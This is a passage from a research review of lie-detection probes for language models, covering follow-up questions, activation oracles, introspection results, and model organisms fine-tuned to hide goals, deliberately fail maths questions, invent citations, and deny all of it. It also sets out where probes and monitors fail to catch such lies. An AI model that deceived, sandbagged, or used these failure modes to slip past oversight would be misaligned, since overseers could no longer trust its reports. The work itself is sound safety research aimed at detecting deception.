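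A probe trained on DolusChat, a large set of paired truthful and deceptive replies to the same prompts, also reached 0.906 on Llama without a question. In *Scaling Trends*, Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes trained on such pairs to choose which replies needed expert review while training other models. False alarms could rise to impractical levels when the probe's training data came from a different source than the replies under review. So a signal can be readable before any question but still hard to read with a probe trained on data from another source. A question might help by making different kinds of lies look more alike to the probe, even if it adds no new information about them.

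In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested the factual knowledge of three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they collected up to 1,000 different answers from the model. They scored every answer and counted how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one. One score came from a linear probe that read the activations after the question and answer. Another was the probability the model gave to "correct" when asked whether the answer was correct.

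One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were right, so there were eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. When asked to judge the answers, Gemma 2 9B gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.980 and ranked five of the eight pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, although the model had not been asked to judge the answers.

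The probe did better than asking the model in all twelve combinations of model and type of fact. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In early experiments, Gekhman and colleagues also found that the probe did about as well when a prompt asked the model to verify the answer as it did without the prompt. If that holds generally, such a prompt adds little for facts of this kind. But they gave no figures for this comparison, and the prompt had instructions both before and after the answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a suffix.

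In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to add it to the list themselves. The model's internals evidently distinguished the right answer once the model had read it, but this does not show that they encoded the answer beforehand. The supplied answer may have prompted a new computation, as an appended question may do.

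### The mixed results from FIBS

The strongest evidence for asking a follow-up question comes from tests on political censorship. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 sensitive questions, for instance about Hong Kong's elections. These models sometimes answer with falsehoods that match the government's position. The researchers read the activations once at the answer and once after "Did you respond truthfully?". On the larger Qwen models, all four kinds of probe did better with the follow-up question and the contrast score. With both, every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model with 9 billion or more parameters.

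These readings differed in more than the appended question. The contrast score cancels some of the topic's influence, which matters because the honest answers for some models came from as few as two of the 90 questions. The reading with an appended question also left out the model's reasoning, which the Qwen chat format deletes, while the reading without one kept it. The probes were trained on little reasoning, so that text may have been outside their training distribution.

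A more basic problem is that most FIBS labels depend on the reply to a follow-up question, so a probe trained on them has mostly learned to recognize false short replies, such as "Yes.", from the activations. It may miss a lie in the middle of a paragraph about Hong Kong even if the model represents that lie clearly. Removing the question at reading time therefore tests how well the probe generalizes to a new format, and a poor score is weak evidence that the information was missing. For a fair test, the researchers would have to train a second probe on the same conversations without the follow-ups, labelling each by whether the first reply was a lie.

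The probes did well without an appended question on models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their axial probe, read at the denial itself, with the published results for the Did-You-Lie probe on seven such models. The median AUROC was 0.94 for the axial probe, without a question, and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe, with one. They also applied the same kind of probe as their own to the same seven models after a follow-up question, which allows a closer comparison. The last column below shows the average of those scores.

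| Models | Did-You-Lie probe, question appended | Axial probe, nothing appended, reasoning kept | Axial probe, question appended, reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with a hidden agenda or habit | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Two that conceal what they assume about the user's gender | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| One that fails maths questions on purpose | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Median of the seven | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

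The gap between 0.75 and 0.94 is poor evidence against appending a question. The axial probe combines six layers and many tokens, while the Did-You-Lie probe reads one layer at one token. When Hollinsworth and colleagues replaced the axial probe with a linear probe on a single layer, the median fell to between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The type of probe therefore accounts for about half of the gap at the best layer and all of it at the worst. The training data and the honest answers used for comparison also differed, and the published Did-You-Lie scores include a second base model.

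The two columns for the axial probe are more informative. Its readings with and without the question were almost equally good on the four models with hidden agendas, but those with the question were clearly worse on the two gender models. However, the columns also differ in whether the reasoning stayed in the text. The gender models state in their reasoning that they know the user is male or female, which gives an obvious advantage to a probe that can read the activations at a denial after that statement.

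Another of their experiments suggests that this advantage can be real. They gave each model exam questions with a hint pointing to an answer it did not believe, then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. On Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3, keeping the reasoning raised every AUROC even though the appended question stayed the same. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 98–100% of the deceptive cases but only 60–74% of the honest ones, so some of the gain may come from the reasoning text.

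Deleting the reasoning means the model has to process its reply again in a shorter text, so its activations differ from those it had when it wrote the reply. Even a probe that detects the lie with high accuracy shows only that the model can recognise the lie on rereading, not that it represented the lie while writing.

### Putting the question to a second model

Researchers can also ask a question without adding it to the subject model's text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It is usually a copy of the subject model with a small set of extra trained weights. The researcher runs the subject model on the text and records its activations. The oracle receives a prompt with one placeholder for each recorded token, followed by a question in ordinary language. The researcher replaces the oracle's activations at the placeholders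 with the recorded ones, so the oracle answers from the activations without seeing the text.

The subject model never processes the question put to an oracle, so its activations cannot depend on that question. One could therefore ask an oracle "Did the assistant respond truthfully?" about activations recorded at the word "Sydney". Hollinsworth and colleagues used an oracle on their hidden-goal models, but they gave it activations from text that already ended with a follow-up question and a prefilled "Yes.", so their results don't show whether the information was readable before the question. The oracle's median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for both the axial probe and the self-report logit, but it also had more information because it received every layer at every token.

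Even without a suffix, an oracle would not settle the original dispute, because it is a full language model that contains its own information about capitals. If the activations encode that somebody asked for the capital of Australia and received the answer "Sydney", the oracle can infer that the answer is false even if the subject model did not. The computation that might have happened at the appended question can now happen inside the oracle, where it is no easier to distinguish from reading what the activations already contain.

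Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", while giving clues about it. An oracle might guess the word from the clues, as a human player would, so as a control they also recorded activations while the model wrote fixed or uninformative text. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B still recovered the word well from the models that had learned to give clues. Since the text gave little away, the information must have come largely from the subject model. Lies are harder to control for in this way because the false statement is itself part of the text.

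Their main finding is that an oracle can receive information and fail to report it. They trained new oracles on the activations of the secret-keeping models, expecting each to specialize in its own model. For one group of models, the original oracle named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. Perhaps these oracles learned to leave the word out because it was present throughout training and never helped them answer anything. An oracle that reports no lie may therefore still have received the relevant information.

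### An experiment that could decide between the views

A better test would use lies that the subject model generated itself, and would keep every word of the original text, including any reasoning, when the suffix is added. The researchers would read the activations at the last word of the text, at the end marker, after a placebo suffix and after a question about lying. They would train a separate probe for each position, using the same conversations, labels, layers and type of classifier. They would also test every probe on kinds of lie missing from its training data, since a question may help mainly with generalizing to those.

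The placebo should match the real question in length and form. "Did you mention a colour?" would be better than a request to count letters, because it also calls for a yes or no answer about the earlier reply. It would be better to use several placebos, since each may interfere with the signal differently. If readings taken at the end marker and after the placebos detected lies as well as readings taken after the question about lying, that question would have no special role. If the question improved detection, the researchers would still need to find out whether the model retrieved a judgement it had already made or formed one in response to the question.

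To find out, they could block attention from the suffix to chosen earlier tokens. A layer gives each pair of tokens a score a(t, s), and the weight that token t places on token s is

weight(t, s) = exp(a(t, s)) / Σᵤ exp(a(t, u))

where the sum runs over all the tokens that t can attend to. Setting a(t, s) to minus infinity makes the weight zero, so nothing passes directly from s to t. Suppose a token in the question has scores of 2 for "Sydney", 1 for the end marker and 0 for one other token. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With "Sydney" blocked, they become 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The remaining tokens receive more weight than the model is used to, which may disturb it, so the researchers should also block the same number of irrelevant tokens for comparison.

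The most useful version of the test would let the question attend only to itself and the end marker. The model processed the end marker before the question was added, so the marker can carry only what the model had computed by then. If the probe still detects the lie, that earlier computation provided enough information for detection. However, the marker might carry only the materials for a judgement, such as "Sydney" and "capital of Australia", which the model could then compare while processing the question.

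Researchers could separate these cases by controlling the layers in which the question can attend to the reply. Bersia and Gaintseva mention earlier work that traces the recall of facts to a model's middle layers. If the question can attend to the end marker only in later layers, the model has little opportunity to recall Canberra again. If a probe still detected the lie, that would be strong evidence that the judgement already existed. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have stored the judgement at another token. Researchers could then let the question attend to the rest of the reply, one group of tokens at a time and still only in the later layers, to see whether the probe detects the lie.

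Researchers would also need to check that the restriction prevents new computation, and they could use the 48 chairs and 37 desks from the furniture example to do it. They would ask for the total with attention blocked in the same way. If a probe could still read 85 at the end of the question, either the model had added the numbers unprompted or the late layers were enough to do the sum. A matching probe at the end marker, before the question, would help distinguish between these explanations.

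## Whether the reading tracks belief, the coming answer or the instruction

Researchers who knew when a model computed the signal that a probe reads would still need to know what the signal represents. Suppose a model's system prompt orders it to lie, it tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a probe gives a high score after the question "Did you lie?". The model may represent its statement as false, but the same activation may also encode the answer it is about to give, the order to lie, or a character it is playing. These usually occur together in training data, so a probe can learn any of them and still do well on similar tests.

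### Comparing a probe with the model's own answer

The self-report logit shows how much a researcher could learn from the coming answer alone. It is itself a kind of linear probe. To choose its next word, the model multiplies its final activation h by a set of weights for each word and turns the results into probabilities. After "Did you respond truthfully?", the logit is

log p(No) − log p(Yes) = (u_No − u_Yes) · h

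where u_No and u_Yes are the model's weights for the two words. The model's own training fixed this direction. A trained probe is worth the extra work only if some other direction, or an earlier layer, does better.

The logit can have a high AUROC even if the model's most likely answer is always a denial. If the admitting answer has a probability of 5% after a lie and 0.5% after an honest reply, the logits are about −2.9 and −5.3, so the lie still ranks higher. The logit fails to separate lies from honest replies only if the admitting answer is as likely after honest replies as after lies.

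Prefilling the answer does not fully separate a probe's reading from the answer the model would have given. A model that was about to say "No" may process a prefilled "Yes." as an unexpected word, and a contrast score could pick up that effect.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with the logit on three kinds of lie that a reader could not identify from the transcript alone. For the exam questions with hints, they kept only questions that the model had answered the same way in all ten neutral runs, which left 197 to 601 questions per model. The table gives AUROCs.

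| Test | Probes | Self-report logit |
|---|---|---|
| Denials of a hidden goal, median of eight models | 0.908 (axial probe) | 0.913 |
| Exam questions with a hint, Qwen3.5 models from 9 billion parameters up | Near 1 (axial probe) | Near 1 |
| Political censorship | At least 0.98 from 9 billion parameters up (all four probes) | 0.70 to 0.96 across the Qwen models |

On hidden goals, the probe had no advantage over the logit on average, as the deflationary view predicts. But equal medians do not show that the two use the same information, because they could make mistakes on different cases. A better check would compare lies and honest answers that have the same logit. If the probe still separates them, it is using information that the coming answer does not contain.

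We can learn little about the larger Qwen models from the exam questions, because neither method left much room for improvement. The axial probe did better than the logit on Qwen3.5-2B and on two of the Nemotron models. The follow-up question is what the model would have answered without the hint, and some models may represent the relevant facts but be unable to use them to answer well.

Censorship gives the best evidence against the deflationary view. At 0.70, the logit ranks a truthful answer above a false one in 30% of pairs, while the probes do so in at most 2%. The training that taught these models to repeat the government's position may also have taught them to affirm it when asked. That would make the logit a weaker signal without removing the information from the activations.

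The probes may instead be detecting a recited official position. Researchers could test this with true statements that match the government's line on the same topics. Hollinsworth and colleagues' test was also easier than real use would be, because they kept only answers that another model scored above 90 or below 10 on a 0-to-100 scale of falsehood.

In Cooney and colleagues' test with 50 unrelated questions, a classifier trained on the probabilities of the answers scored 0.81, and one trained on the activations scored 0.76. The final activation determines those probabilities, so it contains at least as much information as they do. But a classifier on 50 probabilities has far fewer weights to learn than one on 50 activations of several thousand numbers each, and it is less likely to overfit. So a probe that scores lower than the logit may simply have been harder to train.

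### When the label matches the instruction

Researchers often collect lies by telling a model to deceive in some conversations and to be honest in others. A probe trained on this data may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested this by following both kinds of instruction with inserted responses that stated nothing relevant, so none of them could be a lie. Probes that read the activations over the inserted words still distinguished the instructions, with an AUROC between 0.989 and 1.000 in two model families. The AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.95 when both the conversations and the wording of the instructions were new to the probes.

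Whether a dataset can separate lying from being told to lie depends on how often the model disobeys. With equal numbers of the two instructions, the share of cases in which the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree is

γ = ½ [ (1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive ]

where d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of cases in which the model lies under each instruction. In Jayabahu's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B lied in 11.8% of cases when told to be honest and in 68.8% when told to deceive, so γ was (0.882 + 0.688)/2 = 0.785. The remaining 21.5% of cases can show which label a probe follows. Gemma 2 9B obeyed both instructions every time, so γ was 1 and no test on that data could tell the two labels apart. The most obedient models therefore provide the least informative data. To collect 25 cases of disagreement, a researcher needs about 100 trials at a γ of 0.75 but 2,500 at 0.99.

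The Did-You-Lie probe may detect pressure to lie rather than lying itself, because every liar in its training data had been told to lie and every honest speaker had been told to be honest. Varied Deception pairs lies and prompts in the same way, so the probe's success there shows that it generalises to new prompts but does not rule out this possibility.

In SHADE-Arena runs with a hidden task, the agent's system prompt contains that task throughout, but its steps count as innocent until it starts on the task. A probe that detected only the instruction would flag those early steps too, so these results are better protected against that explanation. The control is only partial, because innocent steps also come from honest runs, which have no hidden task. Calculating the AUROC only within runs with a hidden task would test this more directly.

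A related ambiguity can make a model look as if it has lost track of the truth. In Jayabahu's main experiment, a model knows a secret bit, either 0 or 1, and has learned to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the task requires are always the same. With rivals they are always opposite, so for any fixed probe

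AUROC for truth = 1 − AUROC for the required answer

On a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with reinforcement learning to play the game, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth when tested on conversations with rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for truth. The model's internals contained information about the truth throughout, so a score below chance does not show that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

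These probes read the last token before the model answers, as a probe placed after a follow-up question often does. But the prompt stated the secret bit, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain as copying. That result comes from a model instructed to deceive, because reward training failed to produce the same behaviour in the harder game.

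### Characters, likely answers and obedient answers

von Klinski and colleagues looked for other features that probes confuse with truth. Besides their role-play data, they built three tests in which truth goes against a feature that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model expects another wrong one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell it to express that belief.
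- **Compliance.** The user asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer comes as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives the AUROC of each probe on Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means the probe always ranks the true answer as more truthful.

| Probe | Answers under original prompts | All answers under character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
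|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Plain statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Zou, honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
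| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

The Did-You-Lie probe does well on likelihood and persona belief but badly on compliance. In 86% of the compliance pairs, it rates an obedient wrong answer as more truthful than a disobedient right one. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that training models to be both honest and obedient links the two internally. The Did-You-Lie training data would not separate them, because its lies and honest answers both followed instructions.

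The probe's score also falls from 0.901 to 0.328 when all the answers follow the character's prompt. One plausible reason is that the model is still in character when it processes the follow-up question. A model playing a flat-earther may well answer "Yes" if asked whether it lied when it called the Earth round. The probe would then rank the answers the wrong way round whether it reads the character's beliefs or the coming "Yes" or "No". Computing the self-report logit on the same conversations would help to show which of the two it reads.

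None of the three features explains the whole failure. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe was almost perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 under the character's prompt. The probe from von Klinski and colleagues did well throughout, without a follow-up question, because they trained it partly on questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer. They designed that data to remove the likelihood and compliance shortcuts, so the probe's perfect scores on those two tests are less surprising than its 0.976 on the characters.

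It is also unclear whether a probe should track the beliefs of the default assistant or those of the character it is playing. von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the default assistant believes, so a flat-earther character's sincere falsehood counts as one. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead consider what the character believes. They trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. With a threshold that flags 2% of honest denials, their probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal, in which case the probe's low scores would be correct. A user who receives false information might prefer to define lies by the default assistant's beliefs, but somebody looking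 for deliberate deception needs to define them by the character's.

### A readable property may not affect the answer

Suppose the persona changes two numbers in an activation, one that a truth probe reads and another that determines the answer. The probe will predict the answer well even though the number it reads has no effect on it. To test for this, researchers can remove the probe's direction u, scaled to length one, from the activation:

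h′ = h − (h · u) u

If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The first number, which the probe reads, is now zero, but an answer that depends only on the second number stays the same.

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) tested models from four families. When the models played a European scholar living in 1500, they affirmed 41–89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3–6% without the persona. Their truth readings shifted in the same direction, but removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0–13%. A probe placed where the model generates its answer correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94, yet it accounted for only 1–18% of the persona's effect.

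Ghosh is confident about the effect but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. A model might also contain several copies of the same judgement, so removing one would not change the answer. *When role playing do models believe what they say* supports the first half of the finding. For nearly every persona, truth probes scored falsehoods that the historical character would have believed as less false than other falsehoods on the same topics.

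Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, gives similar results. In one of Jayabahu's instructed models, steering along the direction that best revealed the true bit affected the answer less than steering along the direction learned from allies alone. When the true bit was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 0.365 to 0.524 with the first direction and from 0.161 to 0.929 with the second.

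*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye et al., 2026) tried to switch off hidden triggers in 16 models with a direction built from the questions behind Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe. This direction worked no better than random ones. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) found that largely separate directions control the risks a model takes and the appetite for risk it reports. Follow-up questions therefore call for caution, because a model's answer about its conduct may come from a different process than the conduct itself.

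A probe can detect lies by reading a property that correlates with lying but does not cause it. A high score from such a probe is weak evidence that the model acted on a belief that its statement was false. Further training could also remove the correlation, since the property could change without affecting the model's behaviour.

### Whether a questioned model consults its own state

When a model processes "Did you lie?", attention lets the new tokens draw on the activations from its earlier reply. The model could use information in those activations that no outside reader would have. It could also evaluate the transcript as any competent reader would, for example by using the fact that Sydney is not the capital of Australia. Most FIBS training labels can be inferred from the transcript, so a probe can learn them even from a model that only evaluates the transcript.

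In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a strict standard for telling these apart. Under it, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. They asked models about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. The models could appear to introspect under a weaker definition but failed this one.

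Much of the recent evidence comes from concept injection, which Jack Lindsey first tried in late 2025. A researcher finds the activation pattern for a concept such as "bread", adds it to a model's activations, and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. The concept does not appear in the text, so rereading the text can't easily explain a correct answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models sometimes detected and named the concept, but very unreliably. Some could also distinguish their own output from words a researcher had inserted into it. If that ability became reliable, prefilled answers could become harder to use, because they work best when the model treats them as its own.

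Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found evidence closer to what probing requires. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered no when asked whether a concept had been injected into its earlier context, but its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt accurately explained how introspection in such models might work, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by just 0.6 percentage points. So a model's activations can carry information about its own state that contradicts its answer, and the wording of the prompt can affect how much of that information reaches the output. The recovered concepts carried only 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, while perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would require about 3.2 bits.

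Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a possible explanation for such partial access. They present evidence that models keep a small set of representations available for report and flexible reasoning, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. A follow-up question has a good chance of detecting a lie that is represented in that small set, but it may miss other lies even when a probe on the original reply would detect them.

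Other results are less encouraging. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that a search across layers and injection strengths found no case meeting Lindsey's strict definition. It also cites work by Lederman and Mahowald in which open models could detect that something was wrong without identifying what. *Introspection or entropy?* tests whether an injection also makes a model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated factual questions, which would mean that the injection had distorted its answers in general. It concludes that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection.

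Shiller (*LLM Introspection*, 2026) repeated several of these experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection, and the models' tendency to deny having mental states made their answers harder to interpret. Shiller does not rule out that the leading companies' models are different, since outsiders cannot test them directly. The sceptical evidence seems stronger for open models, which are the ones researchers use to test probes.

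Even reliable detection of injected concepts would not show that a model can detect its own lies. An injection is an artificial and often strong disturbance, whereas a lie arises from the model's ordinary processing. The more relevant evidence is that probes can distinguish two models giving the same denial when it is false for only one of them, which no reader could do from the text alone. But the difference may come from what fine-tuning stored in each model's weights. The model can use that information when it processes the question, without using any record of what it computed while giving the denial.

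To test whether the subject model has special access to its own lies, researchers could give the same transcript and follow-up question to a second model of similar ability and train a separate probe on that model's activations. If the second probe were just as accurate as the first, the subject model would have no special access. For lies about capital cities, the second probe would probably do about as well. For censored topics, the second model should come from a developer that does not train its models to repeat the same falsehoods, and its probe might be more accurate than the subject model's.

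## How the readings fare on models trained to hide something

Most of the lies discussed so far leave clues in the text that a probe could detect, such as a false claim about a capital city or an instruction to lie in the system prompt. A trained-in lie, which a model learns to tell through fine-tuning, may leave no such clue. If a model has learned to assume that every user is a woman and to deny making that assumption, its "I don't know your gender" reads exactly like an ordinary model's honest answer. Researchers test probes on such lies using model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden trait.

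Lies that researchers train into a model are also harder to label. Suppose they fine-tune a model to say that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The model may still represent Canberra as the right answer, in which case it is lying. But it may now represent Sydney as the right answer, or it may have learned to output "Sydney" without representing the reply as true or false. The answer would look the same in all three cases, but a perfect lie detector should react only in the first.

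Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare a learned reflex of this kind to an opossum playing dead, which fools predators without planning to. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's behaviour without guaranteeing much about its beliefs. Training a model never to confess makes the problem worse because it removes what would have been the easiest evidence of the belief. They see more promise in beliefs that affect a model's behaviour in other ways, such as a belief about the user's gender.

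### Checking that a model knows its secret

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Many were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. When asked about four hidden habits it did not have, Llama without any special training confessed to each one 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. The result of a follow-up question is hard to interpret if an honest model often confesses to things it has not done.

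Cooney and colleagues therefore built their own models. They trained each of seven hidden behaviours into two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and dropped one of the resulting models because it did not lie consistently enough, which left 13 model organisms. Two of the behaviours are the gender secrets, in which the model assumes that the user is a woman or a man. In a third, the model fails maths questions in English but answers them properly in other languages. In the other four, the model avoids helping with things that harm animals, praises Anthropic researchers' work uncritically, invents citations on AI safety, or promotes itself over rival models.

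To build each model, the researchers described its secret behaviour in a system prompt and collected the base model's replies to about 2,000 questions. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the replies. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on the questions and corrected replies, without the system prompt. When asked about the secret behaviour, the fine-tuned model acknowledges it in its written reasoning but denies it in its visible answer.

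They checked for belief mainly by keeping only the denials whose reasoning showed a clear sign of the secret. They also gave the gender and maths models new tasks in which the belief mattered but wasn't asked about. One task was to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, where the past participle depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The gender models used the trained gender in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. We shouldn't expect 100%, because a model can often answer such questions without using the belief. The maths models reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of new maths questions.

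The translation test is better evidence of belief than the models' written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues trained the models on written reasoning as well as on answers, so a model may be repeating what it was trained to write instead of reporting a belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues published one denial in which the maths model's reasoning includes the words "I need to reason explicitly that I am trained to underperform", which echo the system prompt used to create its training data. For the four behaviours without new tasks, written reasoning is the main evidence of belief.

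Filtering by written reasoning also favours any detector that reads the reasoning. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and reveals the secret in its reasoning for 80 of them. The filter discards the other 20. A judge that catches every lie revealed in the reasoning, and no others, would score 100% on the filtered test but catch only 80% of the original lies. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge the circularity. Proving that a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection, so a test of this kind can include only lies that some method can expose.

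### From prompted lies to trained-in lies

Every detector that did not read the reasoning did much worse on the trained models than on Varied Deception, the test of prompted lies. The table gives the medians that Cooney and colleagues report.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained-in | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
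| Strategic-deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, reading the reasoning, also did worse, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 compared with 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies from the two base models. The drop for the Did-You-Lie probe may be larger than the table suggests, because it scored 0.93 and 0.88 on the same two base models in the paper's results for individual models.

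By balanced accuracy, the Did-You-Lie probe looks like the only one of the three to keep a useful signal. By AUROC, it is level with the strategic-deception probe, which reads the denial itself and needs no follow-up question. The strategic-deception probe still ranked most lies above most honest answers, but its threshold was wrong. Both thresholds came from answers to everyday requests, which are quite unlike a model's statements about itself. The Did-You-Lie probe's threshold may have held up better because its calibration texts ended with the same follow-up question as the test texts. If so, part of the benefit of asking the question comes from calibration, and the question need not reveal any additional knowledge.

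Cooney and colleagues trained new probes on each model organism, so outdated probes cannot explain the drop. Results on the prompted gender secret, which used the system prompt behind the gender models' training data, also help to rule out the possibility that the behaviour itself was harder for the Did-You-Lie probe to detect. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 on the prompted secret, compared with about 0.83 on the trained gender models. The other two detectors were near chance in balanced accuracy on both versions. Cooney and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the Did-You-Lie probe's decline and that the other two detectors never generalised to this kind of secret.

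Fine-tuning moved the secret into the weights, but it also took the instruction to deny the secret out of the text. As noted earlier, the Did-You-Lie probe may partly detect such instructions, so its decline could mean either that fine-tuning made the lie harder to read or that the probe lost a cue unrelated to lying. Researchers could test this by putting the system prompt back in front of the trained gender model. If the probe recovered, the missing instruction would be the more likely cause.

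Some evidence that the missing instruction matters comes from models that nobody had trained to hide anything. In *Scaling Trends*, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared deceptive replies written under an instruction to deceive with those that two Llama models produced without one. Their probes, which use no follow-up question, had AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00 on the instructed replies and between 0.53 and 0.72 on the spontaneous ones. The spontaneous replies were a small minority, 122 of 2,928 for the larger model, and some may have been milder or unwitting. Still, this drop resembles the one from prompted to trained-in lies, and fine-tuning cannot be the cause here.

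Jayabahu reports that an apparent difference between models that had learned deception through rewards and models instructed to deceive did not reappear in other model families once the compared models behaved alike. This counts against the idea that training a model to deceive always makes its lies harder to read, but the result does not directly apply to secrets stored in the weights, because these models were given their secret in the prompt.

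### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with the FIBS probes. They tested seven of the same model organisms, all built on Qwen 3.6 27B, and an eighth of their own. When two models denied having the same hidden goal and only one was lying, their probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, even with the reasoning removed.

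The main test compares each model's denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it does not have. The judges kept a lie only if the written reasoning revealed the goal, so this test has the same selection problem as the one by Cooney and colleagues. The researchers then removed the reasoning, appended "Did you respond truthfully?" and calculated the contrast score. The table's last column shows the share of lies the probe detected when it wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials.

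| What the model hides | Axial probe, AUROC | Self-report logit, AUROC | Activation oracle, AUROC | Lies the probe caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud provider to enterprise users | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 94% |
| Avoids helping with harm to animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 37% |
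| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 48% |
| Fails maths questions on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 5% |

The probe's AUROC is between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, although almost none of its training data concerned secrets stored in a model's weights. Probes can therefore detect at least some trained-in lies. But a probe with a high AUROC can still miss too many lies to be useful as an alarm. On the self-promoting model, the AUROC was 0.90 and the catch rate was only 17%. The median catch rate was 40%.

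A probe could also do well in the comparison within each model without detecting lies. Each model's lies all concern one subject, such as gender, and its honest denials concern others, so a probe that gave high scores to any answer about gender would do well on the gender models. The demonstration with two models avoids this problem, because both deny the same goal. Extending it to all eight models would be a useful check.

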